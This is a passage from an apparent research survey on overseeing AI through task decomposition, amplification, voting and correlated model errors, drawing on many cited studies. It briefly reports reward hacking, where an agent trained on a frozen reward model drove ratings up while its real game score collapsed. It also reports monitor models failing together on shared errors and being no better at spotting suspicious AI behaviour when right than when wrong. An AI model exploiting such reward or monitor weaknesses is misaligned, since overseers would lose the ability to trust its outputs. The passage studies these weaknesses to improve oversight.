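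Badly chosen subquestions can also cause errors in a task that can be divided. When workers split a long list to find its second-smallest number, each has to return the two smallest numbers in its piece. If each returns only the second-smallest, the combined answer can be wrong even when every worker has answered correctly.

In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues measured how dividing questions affected the overall accuracy of an early model built on the same base as Claude 1.3. With ordinary chain-of-thought reasoning, the model answered 86.0 per cent of 1,200 multiple-choice questions correctly. When it wrote out subquestions and answered them all in one reply, it got 85.6 per cent right. When it answered each subquestion in a separate prompt that did not include the original question, it got 81.8 per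 cent, which was still better than the 79.7 per cent it got without written reasoning.

Accuracy was about four points lower with separate prompts, but the written reasoning had more influence on the answer. When mistakes were inserted into the reasoning, the final answer changed 9.6 per cent of the time with chain of thought and 33.6 per cent with separate prompts. A score for how much the answer depended on having the full reasoning rose from 10.8 to 20.5. Misleading features in the question, such as a user suggesting a wrong answer, lowered accuracy by 11.3 points with chain of thought and 3.6 with separate prompts. Checking subtask answers is of little use to an overseer unless the final answer depends on them, but that dependence also lets a wrong subtask answer change the final one.

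Using separate prompts splits the work over several calls and also hides the original question from most of them. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Decomposition Tax*, isolated the second effect by running 21 open models through fixed sequences of three or four steps on mathematics problems and varying only whether the later steps could see the original problem. In the worst case, Gemma 3 12B solved 15.0 per cent of the problems when later steps saw only the previous step's output, 55.5 per cent when every step also saw the problem, and 79.5 per cent in a single call. The newer Gemma 4 12B lost 37.0 points when the later steps could not see the problem.

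Much of this loss came from the wording of one step, which asked for a list of the numbers in the problem and the question to answer. Also asking for "every relationship stated between them" reduced Gemma 3 12B's loss from 36.5 to 7.0 points. Showing the original problem again to one later step could also help, if that step came after the one that dropped the information. On all seven models, this worked better than showing it to the step before.

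These results may overstate the problem for oversight. The models had at most 24 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models are thought to have, and nobody needs to divide a problem that a model can solve in one call. But the danger is real for factored cognition, in which workers see only their own question. A worker on the filter report could confirm that a page gives the number 412 without noticing that this is how many pupils joined the study, and that far fewer finished it.

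### Errors in a tree

If workers divide their subtasks again, the number of leaves multiplies at every level. Four levels of five-way division produce 625 leaves (5 × 5 × 5 × 5). If each leaf has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.999^625, or about 46 per cent.

| Levels | Leaves | Leaf error 1% | Leaf error 0.1% | Leaf error 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
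| 1 | 5 | 5% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 2 | 25 | 22% | 2.5% | 0.25% |
| 3 | 125 | 72% | 12% | 1.2% |
| 4 | 625 | 99.8% | 46% | 6.1% |

Keeping the chance of at least one wrong leaf in the largest tree below 5 per cent requires a leaf error rate of about 0.008 per cent. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a model is that reliable, a tester would need to check more than 36,000 leaves and find no errors. If errors cluster, the chance of at least one wrong leaf is lower than the table shows.

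Experiments with real task trees show the same decline. In *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning* (Hernández-Gutiérrez, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2025), Llama 3 70B split problems, solved the pieces and merged the results, splitting the pieces again where needed. One problem was to pick out a given letter from every word in a list. The table shows how often, on this problem, the model solved a leaf correctly, merged a set of answers correctly, and got the whole list right when the examples in its prompt came from other kinds of problem.

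| Words in list | Leaf right | Merge right | Whole list right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 97% | 96% | 93% |
| 20 | 92% | 96% | 71% |
| 50 | 92% | 93% | 42% |
| 90 | 90% | 81% | 11% |

Accuracy on the leaves fell only slightly as the lists got longer, but each list had more leaves. At 50 words, the model made about 17 calls per list, which is roughly six leaves and five merges if it always split in two. With accuracies of 92 per cent on leaves and 93 per cent on merges, the expected accuracy is 0.92^6 × 0.93^5, or 42 per cent, which matches the measured result. At 70 words, the same calculation gives only half the measured accuracy, perhaps because errors clustered in some of the lists.

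Even so, division did better on long lists than reasoning step by step through the whole list and choosing from several attempts. It began to do better at between 10 and 20 words. The researchers derive two conditions that division must meet to do better. The chance of both splitting and merging correctly must be higher than the chance of solving the whole problem directly, and the model must be better at each part than at the whole. Neither condition is sufficient, since small chances of error on many parts, even ones the model handles well, can add up to outweigh the gain.

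In an earlier experiment, the research group EleutherAI gave GPT-3 nested arithmetic expressions, such as (9 + (1 − 3) × 7) × 6. When the model wrote out every step, it solved 66 per cent of the shallowest expressions, 39 per cent of those one level deeper and 17 per cent of the deepest. When it had to answer immediately, the figures were 15, 4 and 2 per cent. Padding the direct prompts with blank tokens, to allow the model as much computation as when it wrote out the steps, did not help.

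The steps seem to have become harder as well as more numerous, because stepwise accuracy would have fallen only to 44 and then 29 per cent if every level of nesting had added the same risk. This is plausible because the model had to copy out the rest of the expression at each step. The share of wrong steps that EleutherAI reported, which rose from 34 to 80 per cent, is probably the share of answers that contain a mistake, since it and the accuracy add up to almost 100 per cent at every depth.

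Accuracy fell even faster when each calculation branched into several others, from 22.0 to 5.7 to 0.9 per cent. The prompt may have caused some of this drop, because one of its worked examples incorrectly gave 4 × 8 + 4 × 11 as 35 + 38. With or without worked solutions, GPT-3 did no better than guessing on a set of harder word problems. The hard part of those problems was seeing which calculation to do, and the written steps didn't cover that.

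### When a wrong leaf does no harm

The 46 per cent in the example is the chance that at least one leaf is wrong. It equals the chance of a wrong final answer only if every leaf matters and no errors are corrected. If a wrong subanswer makes the answer above it wrong with probability s, the error rate in a tree that divides five ways grows by a factor of about 5s per level. With s = 1, a leaf error rate of 0.1 per cent grows to the 46 per cent in the table. With s = 0.5, it grows to about 4 per cent over four levels, and with s = 0.2 it does not grow. Errors in combining the answers add to these rates.

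The value of s depends partly on the question. If the city's official wants to know whether air filters reduce sick days at all, a slightly wrong pupil count in one small trial will rarely change the answer. If the question is whether every figure in the report is correct, any wrong figure changes the answer.

Mistakes can also be caught when the answers are combined. In the experiments with Llama 3 70B, the merging prompt invited the model to fix any errors it noticed. In one case, the model had written a subquestion that referred to a list of words but left out the list. That subquestion and another that depended on its answer both went unanswered. The model noticed this during merging and solved the whole problem directly. This is possible only when the whole problem is easy enough to solve that way, and a missing list is much easier to notice than a plausible wrong number.

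A third safeguard is to build checks into the division. In one puzzle that Christiano and colleagues used, the model had to find the shortest path between two points in a network. The program that divided the question collected two suggestions for the first step, tested whether each was next to the starting point, and kept the better one, so a single bad suggestion did little damage. Asking the same question several times and taking a vote also helps, but only against errors that differ between attempts.

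### Errors that become training data

In amplification, the model trains on the combined answer, so if a wrong subanswer makes that answer wrong, the model learns the mistake and may repeat it when the same question comes up as part of a deeper one. Christiano and colleagues also trained a second model to imitate how the person divides questions and combines answers, to reduce how often they needed the person. Any mistakes in that imitation also enter the training data.

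In their puzzles, the model was always a little less accurate than the team it learned from. Amplification still worked, even though it starts with a model that answers at random, because the team kept producing new answers as the model improved and the old ones dropped out of the data. Early errors can disappear this way, but an error the model makes every time, such as misreading a certain kind of table, would return with each new batch of answers.

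Recursive reward modelling is more exposed to subtask errors, because training pushes the agent towards outputs that the reward model overrates. Suppose a helper overlooks mistakes in tables with two header rows. An agent that happens to put its weakest results in such tables gets better ratings, and training makes it do so more often. The helper's error rate on ordinary reports would then be a poor guide to its error rate on this agent's reports. Leike and colleagues show a simple case from Atari games. When researchers froze a reward model and trained a new agent on its ratings, the ratings kept rising while the agent's actual game score collapsed.

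Leike and colleagues compare the argument for trusting every agent in a series to a proof by induction, in which the first agent is aligned and each aligned agent helps produce an aligned successor. They say the comparison holds only if there is a limit to how far errors accumulate. A training step that nearly always preserves alignment may be reliable enough to repeat three times but not thirty.

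Small models that train on their own answers give some idea of how errors accumulate. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025), models learned to add short numbers, answered slightly longer sums, trained on those answers, and repeated the process with longer sums. In the failed runs, wrong answers at one length lowered accuracy at the next, until performance collapsed. The researchers called this an "error avalanche". When they deliberately added wrong answers, the models tolerated them up to a threshold, which was higher after 20 rounds than after 5. Errors that resembled the model's own, with a digit missing or off by one, did more damage than random numbers. Models tended to get worse with further rounds on sums they had once answered wrongly, even while they improved on sums in general.

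These models answered each longer sum directly. Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Self-Improvement*, came closer to amplification by assembling the training answers from the model's answers to smaller problems. Their condition for this to be worthwhile is

ε + ξ < the model's error rate when it answers the whole problem directly.

Here ε is the chance that at least one component answer is wrong, and ξ is the chance that the combined answer would be wrong even if all the components were right. The combined answer can be wrong only if a component is wrong or the rule for combining them fails, so its error rate is at most ε + ξ. This bound holds even if the components' errors are not independent. Correct components and a working combination rule are sufficient for a correct answer but not necessary, because some component errors don't affect the result.

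In one test, the models learned to find routes through a single room, then trained on routes through more and more rooms, assembled from their own single-room routes. By the end, a model that began with 99.4 per cent accuracy on one room averaged 80.9 per cent on 2 to 13 rooms, and one that began with 79.9 per cent averaged 19.4 per cent. If each room had kept its initial error rate, the averages would have been about 96 and 25 per cent. The better model therefore lost much more accuracy than its errors on single rooms explain. By the end it had to produce the whole route in one go, so it may have learned imperfectly from mostly correct examples.

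In another test, the researchers split long sums into blocks and joined the answers, a combining rule that fails when a digit carries from one block to the next. To add 1160 and 2245, the model can correctly work out 11 + 22 = 33 and 60 + 45 = 105, but the rule joins them into 33105 instead of 3405. Training the model on answers joined this way helped at first and then made it worse. Leaving out sums with a carry between blocks fixed this, and the model then solved even those sums correctly.

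The method also worked with larger models and less artificial tasks, even when many of the answers used for training were wrong. Shin and colleagues had three versions of Qwen3.5 answer questions that take two to four steps, such as finding the year in which the person who issued a certain proclamation died. In the first round, only 45 per cent of the assembled answers were right for the smallest model and 65 per cent for the largest. All three models improved, whereas training on direct answers helped little. The smallest model, which was the least reliable on single steps, improved the least.

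Models trained on correct answers can still struggle to combine skills they have learned separately. In a programming test, the models learned 119 single commands and then trained on combinations of most of them. They wrote 88 per cent of new combinations correctly when every command in the combination had appeared in the training combinations, 73 per cent when one had not, and 46 per cent when none had. An overseer who tested only single commands would have had no warning of this difference.

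## Which errors repeated sampling and voting can remove

An overseer can reduce errors at the leaves by asking the same model each question several times and keeping the most common answer. Paul Christiano proposed this for amplification in 2016 under the name reliability amplification, which means using a model that usually works to build a system that fails much less often. In the basic version, three copies of the model discuss a question, propose an answer each, and mark every proposal they approve of. The proposal with the most approvals wins. If one copy goes wrong, the other two can outvote it, provided they are better than chance at recognising a good proposal. If each copy independently goes wrong with a small probability ε, the probability that two or more go wrong is only about 3ε².

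Amplification needs something like voting because each round builds on the one before. Suppose every round combines 100 answers from the previous round, and one wrong answer spoils the result. If a majority vote of three samples decides each answer, an error rate of ε becomes roughly 100 × 3ε², or 300ε². The error rate therefore falls only if it starts below 1 in 300. A starting rate of 0.1 per cent falls to 0.03 per cent after one round and 0.003 per cent after two, while a starting rate of 1 per cent rises to 3 per cent and then to more than 20 per cent.

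Christiano noted that voting among copies of a model is harder than repeating a calculation on three computers, because a calculation has one right answer and an open question may have many. If there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and the copies choose among them at random, copies that give good answers will almost never agree with each other, so a plain vote leaves the error rate at 1 per cent. In longer work, the copies also have to agree on a plan. Otherwise only the copy that wins the first vote can carry on, and there will be no other answers to compare with its own in later votes.

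The proposal also assumes that a copy is equally likely to go wrong on any question. Voting between copies of one model does not help with questions that the model reliably gets wrong. Christiano addressed these separately, under security amplification, which aims to make such questions harder to find.

### Voting over 100 steps

Suppose a job has 100 steps that must all be right, with a 1 per cent chance of error on each. Without voting, 63 per cent of runs contain an error. If all the errors are random, a majority vote of three samples on each step is wrong with probability 3 × 0.01² − 2 × 0.01³, or about 0.03 per cent, and only 3 per cent of runs contain an error.

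Suppose half of the errors are repeated. The model always fails on 0.5 per cent of the steps, and on the others it fails at random 0.5 per cent of the time. Voting removes nearly all of the random errors, but 40 per cent of runs still contain an error. The table shows the share of runs with an error for other mixtures.

| Share of errors that repeat | Majority of three | Unlimited votes |
|---|---|---|
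| 0% | 2.9% | 0% |
| 1% | 3.8% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 11.7% | 9.5% |
| 50% | 39.9% | 39.4% |
| 100% | 63.4% | 63.4% |

Once a tenth of the errors repeat, three votes already do most of what voting can do, and paying for more makes little difference.

Many steps fall between the two extremes, and on these voting favours the model's most common answer. If a model gets a step wrong 30 per cent of the time, always with the same wrong answer, a majority vote of three samples is wrong 22 per cent of the time and a vote of eleven is wrong 8 per cent of the time. If the model gets the step wrong 60 per cent of the time, voting raises the error rate to 65 per cent with three samples and 75 per cent with eleven.

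Voting does not always help current models much. GPT-6.2 Astra failed 11 of the 544 prompts in Humanity's First Exam every time, so even unlimited voting would reduce its chance of making at least one error on 100 such questions only from about 89 to 87 per cent. However, the benchmark favours questions that models fail, and some tasks have far fewer repeated errors.

### A million moves without an error

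*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) uses such a task, the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player must move a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves, or 1,048,575 for 20 disks. In earlier tests, leading models that wrote out the whole solution at once usually managed five or six disks, but their success rate dropped to zero beyond that.

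Their system, MAKER, gives each move its own call to the model. The prompt contains the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position. The model returns the next move and the position it leads to, which goes into the next prompt. MAKER throws away any response that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format and asks again. It keeps collecting responses until one answer leads every other by k votes.

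If p is the chance that a single response is right, and every wrong response gives the same wrong answer, which is the worst case for voting, then

P(one step right) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

Raising this to the power s gives the chance that all s steps are right. The next table shows the smallest margin that, by these formulas, gives a 95 per cent chance of a perfect run with 20 disks.

| Error rate per response | Margin needed (k) | Responses needed |
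|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3 | 3.2 million |
| 1% | 4 | 4.3 million |
| 10% | 8 | 10.5 million |

The required margin grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, s, so the total cost grows in proportion to s × ln s. At an error rate of 0.1 per cent, a task of a billion steps would need a margin of 4 instead of 3. Putting many moves into one call is far more expensive, because a response is useful only if all its moves are right. At an error rate of 1 per cent, the cost per move rises about 2.7-fold with 100 moves per call and about 23,000-fold with 1,000. Small steps therefore make voting affordable, and models are also more accurate on short tasks.

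The model was GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that does not reason before answering, and k was 3. MAKER finished the puzzle without a wrong move, using at least 3.1 million responses. Meyerson and colleagues had first compared several models on a sample of steps and chosen the proprietary model with the lowest projected cost. They estimated that this choice saved thousands of dollars. The small models' error rates were comparable to those of more advanced reasoning models, and the most expensive reasoning models would have cost more even if they had never made a mistake.

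Discarding long or badly formatted responses helped mainly by reducing errors that recurred on the same step. About one in a thousand responses of normal length was wrong, but beyond about 700 tokens roughly one in ten was, often because the model had misread the position and then repeated the same reasoning. These long responses were too rare to change the average error rate much. But if errors were independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on no more than one or two of the million steps. When the researchers kept long responses and repaired faulty formatting, both votes were wrong on many more steps. Discarding those responses removed some of the excess.

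One step still needed 18 votes. The position listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and in some responses the model mistook the first disk listed, disk 14, for the top one, which was disk 2. It then moved disk 13 onto disk 14. These wrong responses described the resulting position in two different ways, which counted as separate candidates, so their votes were split. When more samples were taken after the vote, the right answer's lead grew. If the misreading had been a little more common on that step, voting would have selected the wrong move and the run would have failed.

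### What the puzzle supplied

The result shows that a small error rate per step does not by itself prevent a model from completing a very long task. Its relevance to oversight depends on how much was supplied in advance. The puzzle already came divided into steps, and every prompt contained the strategy, which was to move the smallest disk to the next peg round if the previous move did not involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish insight, which is working out how to solve a problem, from execution, which is following the plan, and they tested only execution. They also acknowledge that a short program can solve the puzzle.

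All million steps had the same form, so an error rate measured on a sample applied to nearly all of them. The leaves of the air-filter report are less uniform, so their error rates will differ, and a single layout that the model always misreads could make the final answer wrong.

The researchers could also look for repeated errors in advance, because they knew the right answer to every step. They ran GPT-4.1 mini twice on 10,000 sampled steps, and no step was wrong both times. That result is still compatible with a repeated-error rate of 0.03 per cent, or about 300 of the million moves. A program can also compare the finished puzzle run with the known solution, but an official checking the filter report has no such solution and would first need people to answer a large sample of leaves.

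Finally, votes on a move are easy to count because correct responses are identical. The same is true of many leaves, such as the number of pupils in a study. It is not true of summaries, judgements and the choice of subquestions, which can have many good answers, the problem Christiano raised. Meyerson and colleagues tested one way around this problem on multiplication. Copies of GPT-4.1 mini proposed several ways to split a problem, and other copies voted for one of them. The system chose answers the same way. With enough votes, it solved all the test problems with two five-digit numbers and about 95 per cent of those with two six-digit numbers, far more than a single call did. This is a start on dividing tasks automatically, although multiplication problems have exact answers and a standard way to split them.

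### Random errors as a share of all errors

The effect of voting on ordinary tasks depends on how errors divide into random and repeated ones. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured something close to this. They were interested in whether advanced AI would fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically. They asked models the same question at least 30 times and split the error into two parts:

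error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how much individual answers scatter around that average. "Error-incoherence" is variance as a fraction of total error. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and approaches 1 if its errors come almost entirely from scatter.

This fraction is related to, but different from, the share of errors that voting can remove. On a question with two options, the study's version of the measure based on squared differences equals the share of attempts that are right. If a model is right 60 per cent of the time, 40 per cent of its error therefore counts as bias, although a large enough vote would remove all of it. For a model that is right 40 per cent of the time, 40 per cent of the error counts as variance, but a large vote would make the model wrong every time. An alternative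 definition in the paper's appendix matches the effect of voting exactly, because it counts a question as biased only when the most common answer is wrong. Hägele and colleagues did not use it to calculate incoherence because its terms cannot simply be averaged over questions.

The models included Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025 or earlier. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, programming and questions about AI safety. Errors were more incoherent on questions where models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Those questions were also harder, so the researchers compared attempts at the same question. Errors in attempts of above-average length were more incoherent than errors in shorter attempts, though accuracy was similar.

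In the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors of both kinds. As model size increased, the incoherent fraction stayed level or rose on the hardest questions, though the trend was noisy. It fell on easy questions, which matter more for leaves. If the pattern holds in general, better models make fewer mistakes on easy tasks, but voting can remove a smaller proportion of those mistakes.

When the researchers averaged E answers from o4-mini on graduate-level science questions, variance fell in proportion to 1/E and bias stayed the same, as theory predicts.

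Critics first objected to the definition of incoherence. It counts a model that gives the same wrong answer to everything as perfectly coherent, and a nearly perfect model whose few errors are scattered as highly incoherent. A player who randomises on purpose, as the best strategy in some games requires, would also count as incoherent. The researchers revised the paper and the blog post to clarify that they meant only the make-up of errors, not how many there are or how well a model reasons.

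The paper's first version stressed that larger models are often more incoherent, but in most of the comparisons one critic examined, incoherence fell or stayed the same as models grew. Hägele and colleagues now call the relationship inconsistent, though they stand by their finding about reasoning length. Another critic questioned the comparison within questions, because a long argument may be able to support more wrong answers to some questions than a short one can. The scatter would then come from the question rather than the model. Critics also doubted that errors on multiple-choice tests reveal much about the goals of far more capable systems. This doubt matters less here because voting on subtasks depends only on how a model's wrong answers are distributed.

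Voting cannot remove errors that a model repeats across samples, so the reliability of a long task after voting depends on how many steps have such errors. The random share of a model's errors is not enough to calculate this. Suppose model A fails 10 per cent of steps and nine-tenths of its errors are random, while model B fails 1 per cent and half of its errors are random. Voting can remove a larger share of model A's errors, but repeated errors would remain in 1 per cent of its steps, against 0.5 per cent for model B. Even with unlimited votes, 63 per cent of model A's 100-step runs would contain an error, against 39 per cent of model B's.

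### When the samples agree on a wrong answer

*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) measures the repeated part more directly. It calls an error self-consistent if 15 random samples and the model's single most likely response all have the same meaning and are all wrong. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports that the earlier paper found these errors stay as common or become more common as models grow. It also summarises an experiment by Ding (2026) that took 50 samples per question. GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48 per cent of the graduate-level science questions where more than 80 per cent of its samples agreed. Those questions are far harder than a typical leaf, but the result shows that agreement between samples can be weak evidence that an answer is correct.

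*Reasoning Concentrates Errors* compares models with and without reasoning, and reports that reasoning makes errors more consistent. This need not contradict the finding that errors become more incoherent as reasoning gets longer, which comes from comparing shorter and longer reasoning by a model that always reasons. Hägele and colleagues found that giving a model a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence in most cases, which fits both results.

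An error that repeats for one prompt may disappear when the wording changes, so Meyerson and colleagues suggest voting over paraphrases instead of identical prompts. This might help, since the best models in Humanity's First Exam usually failed only one of four closely related prompts. When Faghih and colleagues paraphrased questions for six Qwen3 models, larger models gave more stable answers, as did models with reasoning switched on, but answers still varied considerably. Paraphrasing cannot help if the problem is in the source material, such as a blurred figure or a table with two header rows, because every version of the question refers to the same page.

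### Votes from different models

Asking models from several companies should help if they make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen at random. In a second set of 349 models, they did so 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent at random. Accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often than weak ones, even when they came from different companies.

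Mistakes in the answer keys, like those Vendrow and colleagues found in other tests, may explain part of this. When the key is wrong, good models will agree on the correct answer and be marked wrong.

Models also share errors on other kinds of task. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4 per cent of questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent, less than the best single model's 90.5 per cent. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, while the correlation between human forecasters' errors is typically 0.1 to 0.3.

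Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, worked out how many independent votes a panel is worth. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, much as a worker on the filter report would judge whether a conclusion follows from a finding. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, the panel is worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

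independent votes. With φ at 0.391, nine judges were worth 2.18. However many judges with the same correlation join, the total cannot exceed 1/φ, or about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0 per cent of the time and its best member 71.8 per cent. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. Some of the judges' shared errors may therefore be defensible readings, and a panel might do better on clear-cut leaves. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, which is better than any judge alone but still wrong on about one item in eleven.

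Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that the average correlation between pairs of models is also not enough to determine how larger groups fail. Suppose three models each fail two of four questions, and every pair shares exactly one failure. This fixes the pairwise correlations, but the accuracy of a majority vote still depends on which failures are shared. If all three models share the same failure, the majority is wrong on only that question. If each pair shares a different failure, all three never fail together, but the majority is wrong on three of the four questions.

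Chen measured how often every model fails at once, because no vote or other way of choosing among their answers can then succeed. With 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, this happened on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2 per cent, more than twice what the pairwise correlations predicted. With so few cases, the true rate could be from 3 to 8 per cent, and faulty problems could have inflated the count. Chen also found that, among combinations of equally good models, those with less correlated errors did better. But combinations rarely beat the best single model, partly because nothing in a question indicated which model would be right.

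For oversight, a second model can also act as an alarm, with a person stepping in whenever the two disagree. The alarm fails when both make the same mistake. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied this with 15 open models that judged whether claims were true. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, both accept a false claim at the rate

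p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Gorbett and colleagues read the models' judgements from their internal activity as well as from their answers. With one method of reading the internal activity, pairing models from different families instead of the same one lowered the correlation between the two models from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent, and with another method it rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent. The researchers concluded that accuracy matters more than diversity.

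Correlation should account for a larger share of the errors that models have in common when the models are more reliable, because the first term of the formula shrinks much faster than the second. If two models each accept 1 per cent of false claims, 0.01 per cent would get past both if their errors were independent. At a correlation of 0.26, the figure is 0.27 per cent, nearly all of it due to the correlation. The second model would still be useful, catching about 73 per cent of the false claims that the first accepted, but it would catch 99 per cent if the errors were independent. It is not known whether correlations are similar on very easy claims.

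An overseer can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about each claim and its opposite separately, for example whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. If two models accept both claims, they must share an error. This check exposed between 30 and 78 per cent of the models' shared errors, after a correction for their tendency to answer yes. An overseer of the filter report could ask whether study 14 found that sick days fell and, in a separate prompt, whether they rose. But the check misses the error if both models misread the table and consistently answer that sick days fell.

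## Predicting which subtasks a model will get wrong

Voting does not remove repeated errors, so someone still has to inspect leaves, usually with time for only a few. Suppose a divided task has 1,000 leaves, 10 of them wrong, and the overseer can inspect 100. A random 100 will contain one error on average and none 35 per cent of the time. If a signal ranks the leaves by risk and six of the 10 errors fall in the top 100, the overseer can inspect those instead. With random selection, the overseer would have to inspect 600 leaves to see six errors on average.

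If the overseer corrects every error in the inspected leaves, four remain among the other 900, a rate of 0.4 per cent, compared with 1 per cent after random inspection. This is a large gain if the final answer can still be right with a few wrong leaves, but a very small one if every leaf has to be right. If each error independently has a 60 per cent chance of being in the top 100, all ten will be there only 0.6 per cent of the time. For a 50 per cent chance of catching all ten, the signal would need a 93 per cent chance of placing each one in the top 100.

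Studies of such signals usually report the AUROC, the chance that the signal ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as riskier than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect signal scores 1. The table shows what different AUROC values would mean in the inspection example, assuming that the signal's scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width.

| AUROC | Errors among the 100 inspected leaves |
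|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.0 |
| 0.64 | 2.2 |
| 0.70 | 2.9 |
| 0.80 | 4.6 |
| 0.87 | 6.1 |
| 0.95 | 8.4 |

### Difficulty ratings

The easiest predictor to get is a person's judgment of which subtasks are hard. It works best when the subtasks differ a lot in difficulty. In *How Hard is Math?*, Helzerman, Wilson and McLeman (2026) compared experts' ratings of competition problems with the results of six language models, including GPT-4o mini. Across problems from school contests to olympiads, the ratings were moderately correlated with the models' accuracy. The researchers also looked at 360 problems from the Putnam, a university contest whose problems all fall in three adjacent levels of difficulty. On those problems, the ratings still had a correlation of 0.80 with human scores but were no longer correlated with the models' accuracy.

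Putnam problems are very different from leaf subtasks. An automatic grader also marked the answers, and it agrees with people 86 per cent of the time, so its errors would hide a weak link between difficulty and model errors. But Kelly and colleagues found something similar at the easy end, where models did no better on the questions that all four people solved. The leaves of a well-divided task should also fall within a narrow range of difficulty.

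An overseer could instead ask the model how difficult each subtask is. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, had models rate the difficulty of 60 graduate microeconomics problems from 1 to 10 without solving them. In separate calls, 38 models answered each problem with and without an irrelevant passage, typically 37 words long. They answered each version five times with a request for an explanation and five times without. The passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points on average.

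The next table groups model-problem pairs by the model's own rating of the version without the passage. The last column gives the share of pairs in which the model failed all ten attempts at that version.

| Model's rating | Right without passage | Right with passage | Loss in points | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0–4.0 | 66.6% | 49.0% | 17.6 | 14.2% |
| 4.2–6.5 | 67.7% | 53.4% | 14.3 | 12.8% |
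| 6.6–7.5 | 59.4% | 49.1% | 10.2 | 20.4% |
| 7.6–9.5 | 38.1% | 32.0% | 6.1 | 42.3% |

The models could identify the hardest problems, but their ratings of the other problems were poor predictors of how they would perform. The group rated hardest contains 17 per cent of the pairs and, by these figures, about 27 per cent of the errors, so checking it would find about one and a half times as many errors as checking the same number of pairs at random. When the irrelevant passage is added, the group's share of the errors drops to 22 per cent. The passage harmed performance most on the problems that the models rated easy, which an overseer using these ratings would check last.

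Part of that pattern arises because a model that never solves a problem cannot do worse when someone adds a distracting passage. Each such pair of model and problem counts as zero loss, and these pairs are three times as common in the group rated hardest as in the group rated easiest. If they also scored zero with the passage, removing them would raise the loss to about 21 points in the easiest group and 11 in the hardest.

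The pattern is weaker still in Akimitsu's regressions, which also control for differences between models and between problems. With all pairs included, the damage shrinks by 1.8 points for each extra point of rated difficulty. Without the never-solved pairs, it shrinks by 1.35 points, with a standard error of 0.77, which is no longer significant at the 5 per cent level. With only the pairs where the model solved the problem at least half the time, it shrinks by 0.9 points. These stricter samples may overcorrect, because selecting pairs by their success without the passage favours lucky runs. The average damage is well established, but it is less certain that the damage is concentrated on problems rated easy.

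Other warning signs were missing too. With the passage, models still wrote full explanations, their answers still followed from their reasoning, and they gave the same answer across the five runs about as often as before. They also responded about 12 per cent faster. A worker on one leaf of the filter report will read a page full of irrelevant numbers, and these results suggest that an overseer should not expect a distracted worker to seem unsure. The effect may be larger or smaller there, since the models got about four in ten of these problems wrong even without the passage.

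### Stated confidence and disagreement

A model can give its confidence in its answer instead of rating the question. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini answer each question 20 times and state its confidence each time. On 191 questions from eight sources, confidence in the majority answer had an AUROC of 0.80, which would be enough to find four or five of the ten errors in the inspection example. Agreement between the 20 answers had a lower AUROC, about 0.7.

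The 0.80 may overstate how well a signal would work for an overseer with 1,000 similar leaves. The eight sources ranged from reading comprehension to questions that almost nobody can answer, and a signal can score well on such a mixture just by reflecting which source a question came from. On 306 transcripts in which the model had to judge whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously, none of 39 ways of measuring confidence scored above 0.523. GPT-5-mini was right on 76.8 per cent of these transcripts, but it was about as confident when wrong as when right.

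Better calibration would not have fixed this. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so a model that is right on about 77 per cent of transcripts would be almost perfectly calibrated if it reported 77 per cent confidence on every one. But the overseer could not use those reports to choose which leaves to inspect, because that requires confidence to be lower on wrong answers.

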